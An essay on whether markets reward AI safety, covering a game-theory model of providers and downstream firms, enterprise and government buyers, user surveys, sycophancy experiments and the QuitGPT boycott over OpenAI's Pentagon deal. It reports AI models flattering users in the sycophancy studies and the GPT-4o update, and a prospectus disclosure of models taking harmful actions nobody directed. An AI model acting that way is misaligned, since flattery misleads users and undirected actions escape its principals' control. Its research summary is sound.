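A business that puts Claude or GPT into its own product buys AI from one company and sells the product to its own customers. If its chatbot misleads people, they will probably blame the business first. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out how much safety this arrangement produces. The model has one provider, which builds the AI, and several downstream firms that pay to use it in competing products. In Tsoy's example, the downstream firms are travel agencies whose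 chatbots might give unqualified legal advice to someone who asks about cancelling a booking.

Everything happens in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to spend on making its AI safer, for example by collecting more training data about how to handle risky questions. Every downstream firm benefits.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee. The two divide the gain from the deal according to their bargaining power, taking the other firms' deals as given.
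3. Each firm decides how much safety work of its own to add, using data from its own trade. Only that firm benefits.
4. The firms compete for customers. Each chooses how much to sell, and prices adjust until buyers want exactly that amount.

In Tsoy's model, the firms that buy the AI bear all the losses from accidents, through damaged reputation or regulators' penalties. Everyone looks ahead, so the provider expects firms to pay more for an AI that causes them smaller losses, and this is its only reason to care about safety.

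A firm's cost for each unit it sells is

**c = a + b/n^β**

where n is the amount of effective safety data behind its product. The cost would fall to a if the AI were perfectly trained. b is the extra cost of accidents at the starting level of safety, where n is 1, and β measures how quickly more data makes accidents rarer. If β is 0.5, four times the data halves the accident cost, b/n^β, and leaves a unchanged. With invented values of $10 for a and $4 for b, the cost falls like this:

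| Effective safety data (n) | Accident cost per unit | Total cost per unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.00 | $14.00 |
| 4 | $2.00 | $12.00 |
| 16 | $1.00 | $11.00 |
| 64 | $0.50 | $10.50 |

The first three extra units of data save $2 on every sale, but the last 48 save only 50 cents. At some point the next unit costs more than it saves, and a firm that cares only about profit stops there. The provider's data is also worth less than the firm's own because it is less specific to the firm's business. In one version of the formula, 16 units of the provider's data have the same effect as 4 units of the firm's.

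### What the model predicts

Each firm has a target for the total amount of safety data and adds only what the provider hasn't supplied. If the target is 16 units and the provider supplies 9, the firm adds 7. If the provider then raises its contribution to 12, the firm cuts its own to 4 and the product is no safer. The provider's extra work saves the firm money, but it makes the firm's customers safer only once the provider's contribution alone exceeds 16.

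Tsoy's main result is that competition generally pushes the firms' target above the level that would maximise the whole industry's profits. A travel agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals. The agency gains from those sales, but much of that gain is a transfer from its rivals and adds nothing to the industry's profit. If β is 0.5 and the products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1), the formulas give two competing firms a target about 40% higher than the level that would maximise industry profit. With five firms, the target is about 2.4 times that level.

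Under the same formulas, adding competitors can lower each firm's safety target, so more competitors do not necessarily mean safer products. In a market of the same size, each of the five firms aims for about a quarter less safety data than each of the two would, because it sells less and earns a thinner margin. Competition still makes firms spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated their spending. A provider's incentive grows with the number of firms, since its work is worth more when more firms use it. With enough firms, the provider may do so much that the firms add nothing themselves.

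The provider may still spend too little, because it pays for safety before it bargains over fees. By then no firm has to compensate it in full, so it gets only part of the value it created. Suppose it charges a flat fee plus usage at cost, and its bargaining power gives it half the gain from each deal. In the version of the formula where 16 units of its data have the effect of 4, it collects only about a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. As long as the firms still make up the difference to reach their target, this shortfall wastes money but doesn't make the product more dangerous. Where the provider does all the safety work, its spending does affect the final product, but the comparison is less clear because bargaining lowers its spending while competition among the firms raises it.

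Tsoy also finds that a provider invests more in safety if it profits from a flat fee than if it adds a markup to every token, because the markup discourages firms from using the AI. Anthropic mostly charges by use, which is the worse arrangement for safety in Tsoy's model. The comparison is loose, however, because Anthropic's large customers often pay for both seats and usage.

### How far to trust the model

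Tsoy doesn't test this theoretical model against the behaviour of real companies. Tsoy assumes identical downstream firms, a single provider and an AI useful enough to buy but not so useful that one firm could drive the others out of the market. Real providers compete with one another, and people blame them by name when their AI goes wrong. Tsoy also considers a version in which the provider is liable for accidents and reports similar results.

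The formula also doesn't cover catastrophic risk, which Tsoy deliberately leaves out. Because it describes ordinary errors that become steadily rarer as training data grows, it can't describe a single disaster that would destroy both the firm and its customers. No firm could learn from past accidents how much damage such a disaster would do.

Even for ordinary errors, b includes only the harm that comes back to the firm. In the rule for the company's decision, this is the part buyers bear and act on, plus expected liability. If a travel agency's chatbot gives bad advice and nobody traces the loss to it, the accident adds nothing to b. Doubling what accidents cost the firm, through fines or angrier customers, would raise its target by about 59% when β is 0.5, but would cut accidents by only about a fifth. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do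 to consumers. Competing firms can spend more than the level that is best by this measure, but that could still be too little for the people who use their products.

### What business buyers ask for

Before a large company signs a contract for AI, its security and legal staff usually want to know where its data will go, how long the supplier will keep it, who can see it and what happens if the service fails. AI companies design products with these questions in mind. According to Sacra, Anthropic's plans for large organisations include security controls, tools for administrators and terms for handling data. American companies that run Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, offer to process all data in the United States and keep none of it.

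A seller that doesn't meet these demands can lose revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model when explaining why the company grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026. He also blames customers' dislike of several other Claude models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra, so it is unclear how much data retention contributed. But a business can read data retention terms in a contract before it buys, which makes them much easier to act on than a small difference in how often a model deceives people.

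Business customers are also fairly free to leave. At the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, less than the $17 billion it had earned in the previous three months. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports the company's warning that some large customers could reduce or stop their spending. A provider can't easily ignore a complaint from a customer of that size.

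Business customers often give reasons other than safety for switching AI providers. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work to whichever has the better model for a task. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic started selling a competing legal product. Customers also worry about cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, which concluded that after the companies invested in AI, "the value didn't arrive". Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* identifies both cost and trust as important to business buyers.

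Safety can win sales by earning customers' trust, and Fortune's report that an emphasis on safety had helped Anthropic win large customers is consistent with this. But a bank that wants a "safe" model probably means one that is reliable, follows instructions and keeps the bank's data confidential. The bank has much less reason to pay to find out whether the model would also help a stranger attack somebody else's computers.

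Business customers may keep buying even when a company admits that its models misbehave. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* quotes the first risk in the company's prospectus, which is that its models have behaved in "unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", including harmful actions that nobody directed. Yet Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as they had a year earlier, after allowing for those who left or cut back. They may think such behaviour is rare, or worth tolerating for what the models can do. The growth doesn't prove that they don't care, because they might have spent even more on a model without the problem.

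### When the unsafe customer pays

Some customers are themselves a safety risk. Anthropic estimated that people and companies breaking its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. These customers weren't complaining about the product, and removing them costs Anthropic money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports the company's warning that tighter enforcement could affect its growth.

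Not all of this money came from dangerous uses. According to Mint, the rule-breakers probably include other AI companies training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic has a commercial reason to stop them because they are copying its product. It has less commercial reason to stop a paying customer who harms only outsiders, at least until the harm leads to a scandal, a lawsuit or a new law.

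Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety that its customers haven't asked for. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that the company delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, perhaps because the company wants to sound like a normal business to investors. If he is right, revenue doesn't explain all of its safety spending.

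### Government contracts

Governments buy AI much as companies do. Anthropic's division of revenue into usage and subscriptions doesn't show how much they spend. An agency will want a supplier that can keep secrets and whose system works in an emergency, and a supplier that fails at either could lose the contract. But the agency may not suffer when the system harms the people it is used on, such as defendants in a court that uses biased software.

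Unlike a company, a government is supposed to represent those people too. It can make safety tests a condition of purchase, and a supplier that wants the contract may find it cheaper to apply them to everything it sells. A government can also use its buying power to ask for fewer restrictions, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over safeguards on Claude. Whether it pushes for stricter or looser safeguards depends on what officials want and how closely voters and courts watch them.

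### Selling safety as a product

Companies can also sell safety itself. Ralston, in *How profits can drive AI safety*, argues that investors should back start-ups that make AI safer because they can earn a return by doing so. He used to run the start-up incubator Y Combinator and now runs the Safe AI Fund, which invests in such companies, so he stands to profit if he is right. Like LeCun, he points to air travel, where safety made passengers willing to fly. He also compares AI safety with cybersecurity, an industry he values at $300 billion.

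The companies he has backed show that buyers will pay to reduce risks to themselves. Lucid Computing sells cryptographic proof of where an AI system is running. The AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for AI agents, to make businesses more confident about using them. Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to protect small businesses from attacks. In Tsoy's terms, some of these products could help downstream firms do their share of the safety work more cheaply than if each started from nothing.

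Cybersecurity is a less comforting comparison than Ralston suggests. That industry is so large partly because companies keep selling software with security holes and leave their customers to buy protection. A market in AI safety products could grow in the same way while the underlying models stayed unsafe. It could still do a lot of good, and governments can more easily require a safeguard that companies can already buy.

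Ralston himself writes that some of the gravest dangers are "unlikely to yield to purely profit-driven solutions". His examples are AI systems that threaten human survival, permanent authoritarian rule through surveillance, and a society that can no longer agree on what is real. For these he wants public money, international cooperation and continued research. Protection against such dangers is a common good, as Krueger argued of safety from catastrophe, so a start-up would have trouble selling it.

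## Do users choose safer AI when they can?

Individual users put pressure on AI companies mainly through which assistant they choose and how much they will pay for it, because they can't negotiate safety terms in a contract as a bank can. This pressure favours safety only if users can tell which assistants are safer and are willing to give something up to get one.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) is a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an AI assistant in the past month. It therefore leaves out people who avoid AI altogether because they think it is unsafe. Zou recruited participants through Prolific, an online panel whose members are paid to take surveys, and weighted their answers to match the age and education of AI users in general. Zou works for Profound, which sells marketers tools for tracking how AI assistants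 mention their brands. Profound has a commercial interest in this market, but no obvious reason to favour one assistant over another.

### How easily users can move

Most people in the survey had one main assistant, meaning the one they used for most of their tasks, but many also used others.

| Assistant | Used in the past month | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 85.7% | 58.2% |
| Gemini | 77.4% | 25.4% |
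| Copilot | 35.0% | 4.1% |
| Claude | 34.1% | 7.0% |
| Meta AI | 20.5% | 0.6% |
| Grok | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek | 9.7% | 0.6% |

Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% regularly used different assistants for different tasks. Users who move to a rival lose things such as saved history, uploaded files and habits. But people who already use two assistants have less to lose by leaving one, so they could respond quickly if they learned that it was unsafe.

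Users respond to differences they can see. Claude was the main assistant for only 7% of people overall, but its share for coding was 33%, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Programmers find out within minutes whether code runs, but users have no similar way to notice that an assistant gives dangerous medical advice on rare occasions.

Trust had much less to do with market share. Among people who ranked both assistants in each pair, 59% trusted Claude more than ChatGPT, 66% trusted Claude more than Gemini, and 60% trusted ChatGPT more than Gemini. Yet Claude was the main assistant for 7% of users, compared with 25% for Gemini. This is partly because many people don't know Claude well. Of those who had heard of it but didn't use it, 41% put it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 76% of its users.

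Zou attributes this gap to trust earned through use, but accepts that the survey can't rule out that people start using an assistant because they already trust it. ChatGPT's users trusted it about as much as Claude's users trusted Claude, which suggests that people tend to trust whichever assistant they have chosen. The rankings also reflect people's beliefs about the companies, and those beliefs could be wrong.

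Safety worries seemed to matter more for private conversations. When people declined to use AI for companionship, the most common reason was distrust, and for personal advice it was concern about their data. For coding, work and looking up facts, the most common reason was cost. Someone who refuses to discuss their marriage with any chatbot protects themselves but does little to reward the company with the safest chatbot.

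### What they say they would pay for privacy

To estimate how much people would pay for privacy, Zou asked each person six times to choose one of two hypothetical assistant plans or neither. The plans differed in monthly price, whether humans reviewed the conversations, whether the company trained its model on them, and whether answers contained sponsored content. Zou varied these features independently, which made it possible to estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

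The estimate uses a standard model of choice that gives each plan a score:

**V = (b₁ × review) + (b₂ × training) + (b₃ × sponsored) + (b₄ × price)**

Review is 1 if humans read the conversations and 0 if they don't, and the next two terms work the same way. The chance that someone picks plan A over plan B is e^V for plan A divided by the sum of e^V for both plans. The computer then finds the values of b that best fit people's choices.

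These values mean little on their own, but dividing them by the effect of one dollar on the score converts them to money. If, for example, human review lowers a plan's score by 0.448 and each extra dollar a month lowers it by 0.04, about 61% of people would choose the plan without human review when both plans have the same price. (These numbers are invented but consistent with the published results.) If the plan without review cost $11.20 more a month (0.448 divided by 0.04), the two scores would be equal and people would split evenly. Avoiding human review is therefore worth $11.20 a month to them.

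| Feature | Value per month | Share of choices where it was the main reason |
|---|---|---|
| No human review | $11.20 | 29% |
| No sponsored answers | $6.46 | 16% |
| No training on conversations | $2.97 | 16% |
| Lower price | – | 38% |

People cared least about AI being trained on what they wrote, although public debate about AI and privacy has concentrated on this. They minded much more that a stranger might read it. The value they placed on avoiding human review rose from $9.45 for tasks that weren't sensitive to $15.24 for highly sensitive ones, and the value of avoiding training rose from $2.42 to $4.35. The value of avoiding sponsored answers hardly changed.

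The dollar amounts probably overstate what people would really spend. Together the three features come to $20.63 a month, more than the price of Claude Pro, yet only 18% of the participants had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. Nobody had to pay anything in the experiment. The estimates also exclude the cases where people rejected both plans, which might be the cases where they were least willing to pay. Zou recommends treating the amounts as relative values, and the order of the three features is more believable than any single figure.

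Privacy is also just one part of safety, and one of the easier parts to sell, because a company can promise in one sentence that no human will read your conversations, and customers can compare that promise with a rival's. None of the plans listed how often the assistant would give harmful advice or encourage a delusion, so the experiment can't show what people would pay to avoid those things.

### Concern, knowledge and action

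More than 80% of the people surveyed were worried about how companies used their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant trained on those conversations. Zou counted how many of five protective steps each person had taken, such as deleting their history, using temporary chats or paying for a more private plan. People who knew their assistant's training policy had taken 0.34 more steps on average than similar people who didn't. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more steps.

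Zou concludes that privacy is a problem of information, since people already care and mostly need to know more. That is plausible, but the comparison slightly overstates the importance of knowledge. People either know the policy or don't, while concern can rise by up to four points, which would be associated with about 0.67 more steps. People may also gain some of their knowledge by taking action, since someone who opens the settings to turn off the assistant's memory may read about training there.

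A small field study suggests that information alone may not be enough to change how people use AI. For *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that sends each chatbot reply to another AI model, by default one from a different company, and flags problems such as flattery, overconfidence or invented facts without blocking anything. After 45 frequent chatbot users had tried it for two weeks, nearly all said they were more aware of possible harms, but this didn't necessarily lead to a visible change in behaviour. One participant reported putting less emotion into prompts after noticing how much the chatbot flattered them. The study was too small and short to rule out a modest effect. Still, awareness improved much more clearly than behaviour, and p in the rule for the company's decision depends on users both noticing problems and acting on them.

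### Bidding for a data-security label

People might act more readily if they could buy a trustworthy answer about which product was safe. Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, tested this with 610 online participants and real money, in coins worth two cents each. The experiment worked like this:

1. Participants chose between an ordinary basket of products worth 20 coins and one worth 35 coins that an AI system had personalised. To get the personalised one, they had to let the system use their personal data.
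2. If the data leaked, a seller's pricing algorithm would use it to charge them 30 coins more in a later purchase. Some participants knew that the chance of a leak was 30%, while others knew only that it was between 10% and 50%.
3. They then bid up to 30 coins for a label that would remove the risk in a second round. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much bought the label at that price. Since a bid affected only whether they bought the label, and not what they paid for it, they had no reason to understate what it was worth to them.

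A comparison group faced the same odds of paying 30 extra coins, but through a lottery instead of a leak. When participants knew the exact odds, about half of each group chose the AI, so the risk of a leak deterred no more people than the lottery did. When they knew only a range for the odds, 56% of the lottery group chose the AI, compared with 42% of those whose preference data might be leaked and 34% of those whose age, gender and income might be leaked.

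Real users are closer to the people who knew only a range, or worse off, since companies rarely publish even that. Those people avoided the AI altogether. If real users do the same, a careful company loses customers along with a careless one and earns nothing extra for being careful.

People who had chosen the AI bid an average of 17.7 coins for the label, more than the AI's 15-coin advantage over the ordinary basket. A 30% chance of losing 30 coins costs 9 coins on average, so they bid almost twice what the protection was worth in money. Erlei and colleagues take this as a sign of strong demand for transparency.

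There are two reasons to be cautious about that. The average includes the lottery group, whose members bid about as much as everyone else even though they were bidding to avoid a random charge, not a leak, so much of the demand may have been for certainty rather than privacy. The bids were also close to the middle of the permitted range, as they would be if many participants had guessed. Better evidence of a concern for privacy came after the researchers revealed the outcomes. People whose data had leaked raised their bids by about 3 or 4 coins, while people who had lost the lottery hardly changed theirs. But if customers start paying for security only after a leak, they reward the safer company too late to prevent that leak.

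The label in the experiment was also perfectly accurate, which real privacy labels often aren't.

### Assuming that the model thinks like its user

Users have less reason to look for a safer assistant if they believe theirs will choose as they would. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) tested 300 Americans for this belief in January 2025. The participants first made nine choices about risk, waiting for money, sharing and simple games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, would choose on average if it acted for a busy human user, and earned a bonus if they came within 10% of the right answer.

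In one task, people could bet any part of 100 tokens on a 35% chance of tripling it. They bet 32 tokens on average and predicted that the AI would bet 36, but it bet only 12. In another, they could give any part of 100 tokens to a stranger. They gave 27 and predicted that the AI would give 32, but it gave 49. In all nine tasks, the average prediction was much closer to people's own choices than to the AI's.

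People also expected the AI to resemble them personally. Everyone was predicting the same model, but those who gave more expected it to give more, and those who took bigger risks expected it to take bigger risks. People with more experience with AI made the same mistake and were no more accurate.

Caution with a bet and generosity to strangers aren't safety faults, and a newer model might come closer to what people expect. But He and colleagues think people will still tend to expect an AI to choose as they would, even after GPT-4o, because people who disagree with one another can't all be right about the same model. They also show with a mathematical model that users with these beliefs would hand over too many decisions to AI. A user who makes this mistake will see little need to pay for an assistant that follows their wishes more closely.

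### Do users prefer flattery?

Users might choose a sycophantic chatbot over a safer one even after trying both. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half used a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, and the other half used a version instructed to treat it as unreasonable and unjustified.

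People who talked to the approving version came away surer that they had been right and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more, and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. A second experiment, in which 804 people read replies about an invented conflict, gave similar results. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published a later version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants.

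Participants were about as likely to call the approving version objective or fair as the disapproving one. This makes it hard for market pressure to discourage flattery, because users who mistake praise for an honest opinion see nothing to complain about. Cheng and colleagues conclude that AI companies have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it brings users back.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. In March 2026, 1,510 Americans each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give away and how to estimate a tax bill. They said which way they were leaning, then either decided alone or first talked to a chatbot for up to four minutes. The chatbot was either an ordinary assistant or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

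Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. On average, 62% of its points supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the more flattering version. But users liked the more flattering version slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. People asked for the same chatbot again about 65% of the time. The flattering version lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, although this difference could be chance. Because the researchers carried out some of these requests, participants had more reason to answer honestly than in a hypothetical survey.

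The two results can both be right, because the studies compared different amounts of flattery.

| Study | Less flattering chatbot | More flattering chatbot | Users preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Treats the user as in the wrong | About as approving as commercial models | The more flattering one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | About as flattering as commercial models | More flattering than any of 54 other models they tested | The less flattering one, slightly |

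The first study compared commercial models with less flattering ones, and the second compared them with more flattering ones. People seem to like being agreed with up to roughly the level that companies already offer, and to find more of it slightly annoying or useless. If so, the market discourages companies from making their models either much more flattering or much more critical. Neither study tested replacing an ordinary assistant with a friendly but even-handed one, which is the change a company worried about sycophancy would be most likely to make. The studies also covered different topics, and a person may want an accurate answer about tax but sympathy about a quarrel.

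The studies also suggest different levels of harm from ordinary flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary assistant made people's choices less extreme than deciding alone. It also made them more accurate in tasks with a right answer, apparently because it still mentioned things they had overlooked. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the results, and 82% expected the chatbot to push people further the way they were leaning. Cheng and colleagues found that an approving chatbot left people less willing to make amends than a critical one did. But they had no group that decided without AI, so their experiments can't show whether an approving chatbot is worse than none.

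Conlon and Schwardmann's flattering version tended to improve accuracy less than the ordinary assistant did, though not always by a clear margin, and it made people more certain that they had chosen well. Users disliked it only slightly, so a company would lose little by selling it. Without knowing which model they had, users preferred OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to the older GPT-4o, and this preference was roughly three times as large as their dislike of the extra flattery. This fits Mowshowitz's view that customers reward better behaviour, but less than they reward capability.

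### What happened with GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that praised almost anything users said. People posted absurd examples online, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The company later said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, including the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give single replies. It also said people who tried the update before its full release had seemed to like it, although some of the company's expert testers had felt that something was off.

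Both experiments help to explain this. Individual flattering replies got good ratings, as Cheng and colleagues would expect, but people complained once the flattery became obvious. OpenAI acted before most monthly subscribers had reached their next renewal date, so it was probably responding more to embarrassment and the fear of losing customers than to lost sales. Market discipline worked here as its defenders say it should, but on an unusually visible fault that anyone could show in a screenshot. A model that was only slightly too flattering might have kept its good ratings and stayed in use.

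Four months later, however, some of OpenAI's most loyal customers got it to bring back a model with a reputation for sycophancy. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some users wanted it back for its writing style or because they had built their work around it, rather than for flattery.

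OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests. It justified this by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users by then, so this could still have been several hundred thousand people. The figure probably understates how many liked the model, because only subscribers could use it and they had to select it themselves. Even so, most users had evidently moved on, and OpenAI could accept losing the rest. Earlier protests had delayed the change by about six months.

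### Paying to protect other people

None of these studies measures what people would pay to protect third parties from AI harm. The three features in Zou's experiment all benefit the person who buys the plan, and so does the label in Erlei and colleagues' experiment. The results therefore can't show whether customers would pay more for an assistant that refuses to help strangers write scam emails or attack a hospital's computers.

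The closest evidence comes from Cheng and colleagues' study of quarrels, because deciding not to apologise leaves the other person worse off. The approving chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, and users still preferred it. This isn't a fair test of how much users cared about the other person, since nobody told them that the chatbot was making them less willing to apologise.

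A fairer test would be easy to design. Researchers could add a feature to a choice experiment that protects only people other than the user, and estimate its dollar value as they do for the other features. People often sound more generous in hypothetical surveys than they are with their own money, so an even better test would have participants bid real coins for a label that protects another participant's data instead of their own.

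## What happens when users leave in protest?

At the end of February 2026, many Americans deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had agreed to supply its models to the US military. The app worked as well as before, but people objected to what the Pentagon might do with the technology, especially spying on Americans or letting weapons kill without a human decision. The willingness-to-pay experiments couldn't show whether users would give anything up to protect others. The boycott, which its organisers called QuitGPT, suggests that some will, at least when a rival offers a similar product for free.

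### How OpenAI got the contract

In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract* (Ekpotu, 2026) reports that on 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until that Friday to allow all lawful uses of Claude or face penalties.

Dario Amodei refused on Thursday 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), he insisted on two exceptions. One was mass surveillance of Americans. He pointed out that the government can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. The other was fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. He objected to these partly on product safety grounds, saying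 that today's models were too unreliable for the job and might endanger American troops and civilians.

On Friday 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply-chain risk". Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had its own agreement with the Department of War. Euronews (2026) dates his post to 28 February, probably because it was already Saturday in Europe. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published on the 28th, dates the agreement to the 27th. Altman later said the company shouldn't have rushed to get it out on Friday.

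OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. But the contract allowed use for "all lawful purposes", and its ban on the models independently directing weapons applied only where law or policy already required human control. OpenAI argued that other safeguards made up for this, because its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and staff involved. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes a US official who said that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the compromise that Anthropic rejected.

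### What the app figures mean

Most reports of the boycott cited a figure from the research firm Sensor Tower. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT were 295% higher on Saturday 28 February than the day before, or almost four times as many. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, so we can't calculate from this estimate what share of its users ChatGPT lost.

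Lee also wrote that ChatGPT had averaged a "9% DoD uninstall rate" over the previous 30 days, where DoD means day over day. Some journalists took this to be the share of users who left each day. The Daily Star's *Users are mass-uninstalling ChatGPT after Pentagon deal, data shows* called it the app's typical daily uninstall rate, and Cyber Daily's *ChatGPT uninstalls skyrocket 295% following DOD deal* (2026) reported that the rate had gone from 9% to 295%. An app that lost 9% of its users every day would lose about 94% of them in a month, and losing 295% of users is impossible.

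The 9% is an average of daily changes in the number of uninstalls. It doesn't mean that uninstalls grew steadily by 9% a day, which would have multiplied them thirteenfold in 30 days. Ordinary ups and downs can produce such an average without any overall growth. If uninstalls alternate between 100 and 150, they rise by 50% one day and fall by 33% the next, so the average daily change is about 8%.

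From 28 February to 3 March, daily uninstalls of ChatGPT averaged about three times their usual level, which added about eight normal days' worth of uninstalls. Its daily US users fell by 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but Lee puts them only 2% below the previous week. Website visits were down 17%, but Lee compares a Sunday with Monday 23 February, so weekend habits probably explain some of that fall. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a paid subscription.

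The effect on Claude was proportionally much larger. Its US downloads rose 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%.

QuitGPT claimed far more participants than these figures can confirm. It counted 1.5 million in early March, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026), and later 2.5 million. The larger figure included people who had only promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott, according to FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been about 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. A protest outside OpenAI's offices on 3 March drew 40 to 50 people, according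 to Open Magazine's *‘QuitGPT’*.

### What OpenAI changed

On Monday 2 March, three days after the agreement, OpenAI published new contract language. It bars the government from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and it covers personal data bought from companies, which Amodei had singled out. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

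The users won a real concession, but less than Anthropic had asked for. Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*, quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the surveillance terms a significant improvement but noted that they did not address autonomous weapons. Other lawyers questioned whether anyone could enforce the new terms. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that the government describes as accidental.

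OpenAI also faced pressure from its own staff. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and one researcher wrote publicly that he didn't think the deal was worth it. A company that competes fiercely for researchers may fear losing a few of them more than thousands of free users. Altman said in a memo that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", which suggests that he was worried about OpenAI's reputation. The evidence doesn't show how much of the change was due to users and how much to staff.

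### Why a small boycott can work

In *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (2008), the sociologist Brayden King studied boycotts of American corporations between 1990 and 2005. He found that companies were more likely to make concessions when a boycott attracted a lot of media attention or when their reputations were already declining. A boycott can therefore succeed without reducing sales much, because managers respond to bad publicity and its possible consequences, such as new laws or resignations. King studied boycotts that newspapers had reported, so his findings are weaker evidence about the many that received no coverage.

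QuitGPT fits this pattern well. The story was simple, with one company refusing and another accepting within hours. OpenAI also had to concede little. It kept the contract and added restrictions that it said matched what both sides already intended. If the protesters had demanded that it cancel the contract, the same publicity might not have been enough.

However, if less than 2% of ChatGPT's 50 million subscribers left, OpenAI could lose as much in a year as the entire Pentagon deal was reportedly worth at most. About 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month bring in $200 million a year. On Saturday, OpenAI could reasonably fear a loss of that size without knowing whether it would happen.

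Calls for a boycott can also attract buyers. In 2020 the head of Goya Foods praised President Trump, and opponents called for a boycott of the company. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023) found that Goya's sales rose by 22% as supporters bought more, but the increase disappeared within three weeks. Claude also gained from supporters' enthusiasm during the Pentagon dispute, and its gains lasted much longer.

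### What lasted

ChatGPT kept growing. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on the day of the deal, reported more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers. OpenAI repeated both figures in an announcement later that spring. In late July, The Information reported that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users, seven months behind OpenAI's target. By 29 September, OpenAI put the number at 1.2 billion. The boycott might have slowed growth in the spring, but OpenAI had already missed its target before the boycott began.

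Visits to chatbot websites show more clearly how the market changed. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a marketing agency's report based on estimates by the analytics firm Similarweb, gives these shares of visits to seven leading assistants:

| Assistant | Oct 2025 | Jan 2026 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 | Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.1% | 64.5% | 54.7% | 55.3% | 56.6% |
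| Gemini | 14.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% | 27.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude | 2.3% | 2.3% | 8.2% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
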